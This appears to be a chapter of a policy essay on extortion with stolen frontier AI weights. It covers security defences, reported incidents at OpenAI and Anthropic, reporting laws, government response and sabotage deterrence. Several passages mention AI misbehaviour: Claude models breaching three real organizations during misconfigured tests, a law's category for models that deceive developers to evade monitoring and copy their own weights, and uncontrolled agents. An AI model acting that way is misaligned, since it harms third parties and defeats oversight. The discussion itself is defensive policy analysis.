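The simplest defence is to let fewer people copy the weights. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, imagines 50 employees with full access. Even if each had a 98% chance of not leaking the weights, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them would (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). With ten employees, the chance falls to 18%. The 98% is an illustration, and the calculation assumes that employees decide independently.

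A short access list also leaves investigators with fewer suspects. But the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how short it should be. Some thought weights couldn't be secure if more than a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. As a partial solution, RAND suggests letting researchers work with a model through software that makes the model difficult to copy.

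Developers can slow the theft of a frontier model by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold it, because such models can fill terabytes of storage. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day (both figures are invented), copying it would take 200 days. By then, the developer might have noticed, or open-weight models might have caught up.

Such limits are difficult to apply because a popular model has to send answers to customers all day. Some of RAND's experts thought the limits would be extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate use.

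Ordinary encryption makes stored weights useless to a thief without the key, but the computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights during use as well, even from people who control the machine. If it works, thieves who copy the protected files can't run the model, and publishing the files would do no harm.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a good next step, but it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists stronger hardware protection for weights as something to develop. Thieves who got the key as well as the weights would have a working model.

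### Telling a bluff from a theft

A developer that receives a demand will want to check its logs, which record who opened the weights and how much data left its network. Skilled intruders may try to erase them, so the developer needs tamper-evident logs, which nobody can change without leaving signs. RAND's SL4 calls for hardware protection of the logs and automatic alerts about unusual entries.

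The more often the company's logs would catch a theft, the more clean logs should reassure it. In an earlier example, the company thought there was a 20% chance that the thieves had a complete copy of the model, and refusing to pay had an expected cost of $12 million. Suppose its logs would show signs of a theft 90% of the time if one had happened, and would look clean 95% of the time if none had. If they look clean, the chance that the thieves have the model falls to about 2.6% (0.02 ÷ 0.78), and the expected cost of refusing falls to about $1.5 million. If the logs would catch only half of thefts, clean logs lower the chance only to about 12% and the expected cost to about $7 million.

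Clean logs are weaker evidence that a system hasn't been breached if the attackers could be state hackers. In the SolarWinds attack, which investigators attributed to Russian intelligence, intruders used tampered software updates to break into more than 200 organizations and stayed undetected for about 14 months.

Logs can also make a real thief's threat more credible, for example by showing that 2 terabytes went to an unknown computer on the date he gives. But they may show that only a small part of the model could have been taken, which would expose a thief who sent a genuine sample and falsely claimed to have the rest.

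Decoys are another way to check what a thief has. RAND recommends honeypots, systems that look valuable but exist to expose intruders. If the thief's sample matches a file the developer planted in a honeypot, the thief may have nothing dangerous.

The developer could also ask the thief to put questions to the stolen model, but that is a poor test because he might have access to the model without having its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on AI companies' security, describes a reported case from April 2026 in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview. Such a group could have passed the developer's questions to the model and returned its genuine answers.

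### Spare copies

Offline copies protect a developer against lockouts, as they do against ransomware attacks on model files. RAND includes backup tools even at SL1, its lowest security level, but its study is about theft and does not cover keeping systems available.

Keeping backups conflicts with preventing theft, because each backup is another copy to steal. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data as one way around a company's main defences. A developer can reduce this risk by encrypting the backups and storing the key elsewhere.

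The conflict is sharper at SL5, where RAND recommends having no alternative way to recover the keys that protect the weights. This removes a route for thieves, but losing a key could make the weights unreadable, so an extortionist who couldn't copy a model might threaten to destroy its key. That risk seems acceptable for a model that could help cause a pandemic, since losing the model would cost the developer a great deal of money but wouldn't endanger the public.

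### Insiders

An insider may already have access to the system, and may also have a grievance. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 adds a program to detect insider threats and stricter approval for sensitive actions, sometimes by more than one person.

Suppose copying the weights took two people. In the example with 50 employees, the chance that at least two were willing to leak them would be about 26%, compared with 64% for at least one. The two would also have to find each other without alerting anyone else.

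Requiring a second approval also helps if the criminal targets an employee. RAND lists extortion as a way to obtain weights, and a criminal could threaten someone with access, then use the stolen model to threaten the company. If a second person has to approve the access, the criminal would have to frighten both people, and either might report it.

Giving employees a way to report grievances might resolve them, which monitoring won't do. Anthropic promises to let staff report violations of its safety policy anonymously, protect them from retaliation, and not use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns publicly. An employee who wants the company to cancel a dangerous launch then has less reason to make threats. These promises would do little to stop an insider who wants money.

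Senior managers can be insiders too. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt controls that even a company's chief executive would struggle to get around. These controls would also make it harder for a developer's leaders to threaten to release an uncontrolled agent.

### The listening device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, a team searching OpenAI's San Francisco offices for surveillance equipment found a recording device behind a television in a conference room. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced it to an engineer who had joined its product team in July 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) says the company believes he installed it around September 28. On October 5, OpenAI's security staff found a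 second device in a bag he had left in the office. The FBI arrested him on October 9, the day OpenAI fired him.

The US Department of Justice confirmed the arrest. It alleges that the former OpenAI employee wasn't cleared to be in the room, where executives discussed confidential research and business plans, according to ACS's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office*. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His lawyer says he will fight the charge, according to Entrepreneur's *A Former OpenAI Employee Was Arrested for Bugging a Company Conference Room*.

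The reports don't mention any attempt at extortion. OpenAI says it has no indication that the employee improperly accessed or took weights, but this is the company's own finding. If the allegations are true, he got into a room he wasn't supposed to enter, which is far easier than copying a frontier model. The search also succeeded within days, but that doesn't show how many devices earlier searches missed.

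Recordings could still help an extortionist by revealing which model the directors fear most or how much they would pay. They could also reveal research methods, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes as harder to contain than weights. A brief conversation can give away an important method, so encrypting files and limiting outgoing data wouldn't be enough.

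### The testers in Anthropic's Slack

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that it had broken into some of Anthropic's internal systems while taking part in a program in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find security flaws. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers tried for several days and failed, and that its AI agents then found a way in after less than 12 hours. The agents used flaws in other companies' business software to reach meeting transcripts, salary information and messages in Slack, the workplace chat service.

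Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral hadn't reached source code or weights. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Inc. Russia, summarizing a *Washington Post* report, adds that Anthropic thinks Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

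Cathedral sells cyber services to the US government, so it has an interest in making the breach sound serious. If it had reached the weights, it would have had good reason to say so, which makes Anthropic's denial more believable. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, studied Cathedral's findings and called them serious.

The case suggests that Anthropic protects its weights better than its office systems, as it should. But Slack messages would be enough for ordinary data extortion. An intruder who learned a secret model's name and what its testers had said about it could also write a very convincing ransom note without having the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says OpenAI also relies heavily on Slack.

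### Costs and limits

Stronger security makes research slower. RAND expects SL4 to require much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels. At SL5, a developer would keep its weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements.

Even then, a developer might not stop the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible. In May 2026, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, developed with AI companies and government partners, set out requirements for reaching it. Some of these requirements depart significantly from current practice. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 measures could stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

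A state that steals a model could then lose it to an extortionist, much as the NSA lost its hacking tools to the Shadow Brokers.

Developers also depend on partners, including cloud companies that run their models and outside testers who may work with versions the public can't use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) describes a mistake at Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic. Test machines that were supposed to be offline had an internet connection, and neither company noticed until July 2026, after Claude models had broken into three real organizations. Nobody stole weights, but the case shows that two AI companies can both miss a basic fault. OpenAI says it will recommend security controls to its own testing partners.

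Finally, better security can't retrieve a copy that has already leaked, and developers may not know how dangerous a model is until they have trained it. OpenAI announced stricter controls for Astra the day after it concluded that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on September 1, confirmed that Astra had reached that level and said such a model needs stronger safeguards during development. If someone had copied the weights in July, those safeguards would have come too late to prevent it, but they could still have kept the thief from taking the finished version or the rest of an incomplete copy.

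## What can governments do before and during such a threat?

Governments can warn likely victims and help a developer respond, but only if somebody tells them that a model has been stolen. A developer may prefer to keep quiet, and American laws on frontier AI mostly allow this until the stolen model has hurt someone.

### Does a developer have to report a theft?

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so the company in the hypothetical case wouldn't have to report the theft when the $20 million demand arrives.

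A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage to property. Cyberattacks count only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. If criminals directed a stolen model in attacks that did $5 billion of damage and injured nobody, the developer might not have to report anything.

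SB 53 has a faster rule for emergencies. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Read literally, this doesn't help with a threat, because a theft doesn't count as a critical safety incident until someone is hurt. The 24 hours wouldn't start even if the thieves threatened to help cause a pandemic.

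Under the law, the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm involves a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. A developer might therefore have to report a model that copied its own weights this way, but not a gang that stole the same files. The law mentions extortion only as a crime a model might commit by itself.

Other parts of SB 53 could still help. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Officials might therefore know something about a secret model before anyone steals it. The law also protects certain employees who tell the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public, which could include a theft their employer was hiding. It exempts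 incident reports from California's public records law, so developers have less reason to fear that reporting an incident will make it public.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* adds a 24-hour limit when lives are at imminent risk. But according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, as in California's definition.

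An earlier version of the New York law was better on this point. The National Law Review's list of the incidents that version covered includes the theft or accidental release of weights, with no mention of injury. New York changed the definition in March 2026, when it brought the law closer to California's. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York can accept federal reporting standards as an alternative, so a stricter federal rule could partly close the gap.

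The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign promise to tell the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of weights. A reasonable suspicion is enough, even if nobody has been hurt. A demand that includes a genuine sample of the weights would probably meet that test, but an obvious hoax wouldn't. A company that hasn't signed might argue that it has nothing to report, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists harms and doesn't mention stolen weights.

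| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does a theft count before it injures anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
| EU code of practice | AI Office | 5 days | Yes |

None of these rules requires a developer to file a report just because it received an extortion demand. Even if the theft in the hypothetical case qualified under California's rule, the reporting deadline would be too late, because the thieves gave the company only ten days.

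Lawmakers had some reason to require an injury. Both American laws cover any "unauthorized access" to weights, which could include an employee opening a file without permission, and nobody needs a report each time that happens. A narrower rule could avoid this by requiring a report within 24 hours whenever a developer has good reason to think someone has taken a usable copy of a model it hasn't released.

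### Reducing the harm of a release

If the main danger is hacking, the developer can use the time before a release to look for software flaws, but it can't make anyone install the fixes. A government sometimes can. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order most civilian federal agencies to install a fix by a certain date, but it can usually only advise hospitals and other private organizations.

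Software fixes still help once the weights are public. The day after WannaCry began to spread, Microsoft issued a fix for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting three years earlier. The fix came too late for computers already infected, but it protected others. A government could pay for similar fixes for old software that no company maintains.

Warnings are most useful when they give people something to do. A hospital can do more if officials tell it which machines to disconnect than if they only tell it that a dangerous model may soon appear. Before a release, officials may want to warn only a few organizations, because a public warning would alert criminals to look for the model. After the release, officials have little reason to limit who they warn.

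Screening DNA orders is the closest equivalent for biological weapons. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether the customer is legitimate and whether the order matches a known dangerous sequence. Screening still works after the model's weights are public, because someone who has the model's advice may still need to buy DNA. But it protects people only if nearly all sellers do it. The 2024 US framework tied screening to federal research funding instead of requiring it of every seller, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the framework. The developer could also use its copy of the stolen model to test whether screening would catch orders the model helped someone design.

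Governments could also ask cloud companies not to run the stolen model, since most criminals would have to rent computers to run it. Cloud companies could look for files identical to the stolen ones, but an altered copy wouldn't match, and the companies don't normally inspect their customers' private data. Confidential computing, which developers want as protection against thieves, would also hide a stolen model from the cloud company running it. Checks on who rents large amounts of computing power would be harder to avoid, as long as cloud companies in other countries made them too.

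Websites can also remove copies, though experience with this is discouraging. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of an early language model called LLaMA. Somebody posted them publicly about a week later. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people went on sharing them.

Cloud companies have more power over an uncontrolled agent than over published weights, because the agent has to keep running on a computer somewhere. Someone who has downloaded the weights can store them on a hard drive and wait to use them until people have stopped paying attention.

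### Ten days to answer

Suppose an American company receives the $20 million demand, with a genuine fragment of its model attached. The thieves threaten to publish the model in ten days.

In the first few hours, the company compares the fragment with its own files and checks its logs. It should also call the FBI, which under a 2016 presidential directive leads the federal investigation of serious cyberattacks. The company doesn't have to be sure the demand is real before it calls. A hoax would waste some investigators' time, but if the threat is real, an early call might let them trace the thieves' computers before the thieves move the files.

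By the end of the first day, someone has to judge how dangerous the model is. The developer has test results but also a stake in the conclusion, so officials will want their own assessment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. If it has already tested the stolen model, officials could have an assessment within hours. If the model was still secret, they may have no earlier government tests to use, and a serious test of biological dangers could take longer than the thieves' deadline allows.

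Someone also has to decide who may negotiate. Families of kidnapping victims often let the police advise them, and a developer could do the same, but it would normally still decide for itself whether to talk or pay. Sanctions give the government only a partial veto over that decision. No public American plan seems to specify who would take over if the danger to the public were too great to leave the decision to a company's directors.

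The decision about warnings can't wait for all this, because repairs take time. But warning software companies early might also alert the thieves and provoke them. Suppose there is a 24% chance that the thieves publish the model if no warning is given, and publication would do $200 million of damage to the public. The expected damage is then $48 million. If an early warning raises the chance to 30% but halves the damage, the expected damage falls to $30 million (0.3 × $100 million). With these invented figures, the government should warn the companies unless doing so would at least double the chance of publication, to 48% or more.

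Stock-market rules could limit this choice. A listed American company must disclose a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. In the hypothetical case, officials might have to decide whether to allow a delay by Friday.

| Step | Does someone have clear authority in the United States? |
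|---|---|
| Investigate the theft | Yes, the FBI |
| Help the company and warn likely victims | Yes, CISA, though mostly by giving advice |
| Judge how dangerous the model is | Partly; government testers have relied on developers' cooperation |
| Decide whether to negotiate or pay | The company, within the limits of sanctions |
| Make cloud companies refuse the model | Unclear; the president might try to use emergency powers |
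| Warn other governments | Several agencies can, but no public rule says when they must |

The United States keeps a specialist team ready for nuclear threats. A similar team for stolen models would need people who could test a model within a day and who already knew whom to call at each developer and cloud company, though it wouldn't need to search cities. Officials could cheaply find out whether the testing or the calls would fail by practicing both with developers before a real demand arrives.

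### Deterring states by sabotage

A state that builds a dangerous AI system could threaten other countries with it. Police can't stop a foreign government, so those countries would have to rely on diplomacy, sanctions or force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring such a state before it has the system. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

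Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state expects its rivals to sabotage any AI project that could give it dominance over them or escape its control. Rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the project, then attack its power supply, and in the worst case bomb its data centers. This threat should deter every state from starting such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already more or less in this position. To make it safer, they recommend that governments agree on how such a conflict would escalate, build data centers away from cities, and let each other see enough of their AI projects to tell a threatening one from an ordinary one.

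The threat of sabotage avoids one weakness of extortion. Alice gains nothing by pressing her button once Bob has refused, but a state that sabotages a project it fears gets rid of the danger. It has a reason to act if

*s* × *p* × *L* > *W*,

where *s* is the chance that sabotage works, *p* the chance that the project would otherwise lead to disaster for that state, *L* the loss in a disaster, and *W* the expected cost of retaliation. Suppose *p* is 10%, *L* is $10 trillion and *W* is $300 billion (all invented). If sabotage has a 50% chance of working, it prevents an expected loss of $500 billion, and the threat is credible. If the rival spreads its project over many hidden sites and *s* falls to 20%, sabotage prevents only $200 billion and the threat isn't credible.

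Much of the criticism concerns whether a state could know when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would struggle to track each other's progress reliably. A state might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. AI research also has no event as clear as a missile launch, so rivals may disagree about when a project has become dangerous enough to justify action.

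In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr question the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Under nuclear deterrence, a state promises to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM it would have to strike first, on uncertain intelligence, against a country that may have nuclear weapons. If *W* includes even a small chance of nuclear war, sabotage could easily do more harm than it prevents.

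In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics partly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. A state could race its rivals and hope to win, or rely on a treaty that nobody has negotiated. Supporters can also reply that large data centers are hard to hide and that AI companies are easy to spy on. The bugging case at OpenAI and the break-in at Anthropic give some support to the claim about spying. States could also begin with limited, covert sabotage, which is less likely to start a war than bombing.

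These replies make MAIM more plausible as a way to delay a huge training project. They give much less reason to think it would prevent extortion with a finished model. Once a state has copies of the weights in several places, destroying a data center won't remove them, and the attack might provoke the release it was meant to prevent. Sabotage also can't deter an anonymous gang that has no data center. And if developers become much better at keeping spies out, as they should to prevent theft, rival governments will find it harder to see what they are building.

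### The US-China incident channel

A government that doesn't know an AI system was stolen in another country could mistake the thief's cyberattacks for that country's own. At their Washington summit in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a way to warn each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese version says "AI incidents". The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

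Neither announcement defines "incident". The investor Stephen Wu asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model would count as one. The Arabic news site Arab48 reports that the White House document also doesn't say how the channel will work or which agencies will run it.

Statements from before the US-China summit suggest that a proposed hotline between the two countries could cover this kind of threat. According to Arab48, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by groups other than governments. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that the proposal included warnings about rogue AI detected anywhere in the world, and about autonomous systems whose actions might look like an attack. A gang's threat to release an agent would fit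 this description better than a threat to publish a model's weights, because publication might do no visible harm for weeks.

American reporting laws could also limit what the US government can share through the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Under the California and New York laws, a developer could keep a theft secret until someone was hurt, so the government might have nothing to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, which would leave out a threat that nobody had carried out.

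Even if the US government knew that a powerful model had been stolen from an American company, it might hesitate to warn the Chinese government, because a rival would then know that the model might be for sale. American officials could instead say which software urgently needs fixing without explaining how they know. But they would have to disclose more to get Chinese cloud companies to refuse to run the model.

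There is no public sign that the United States or China has used their AI alert channel, or even that it is working. On November 10, Bessent described it as a way for the two countries to promptly notify each other of serious incidents involving their models, but he gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

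Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. According to Bessent, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, the two leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, though no written statement after the talks included this. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave November 27 as the date of the next round of the AI dialogue. If the two governments want to use the channel in a case of extortion, they will have to decide whether a credible threat counts as an incident even if the model is not yet public.
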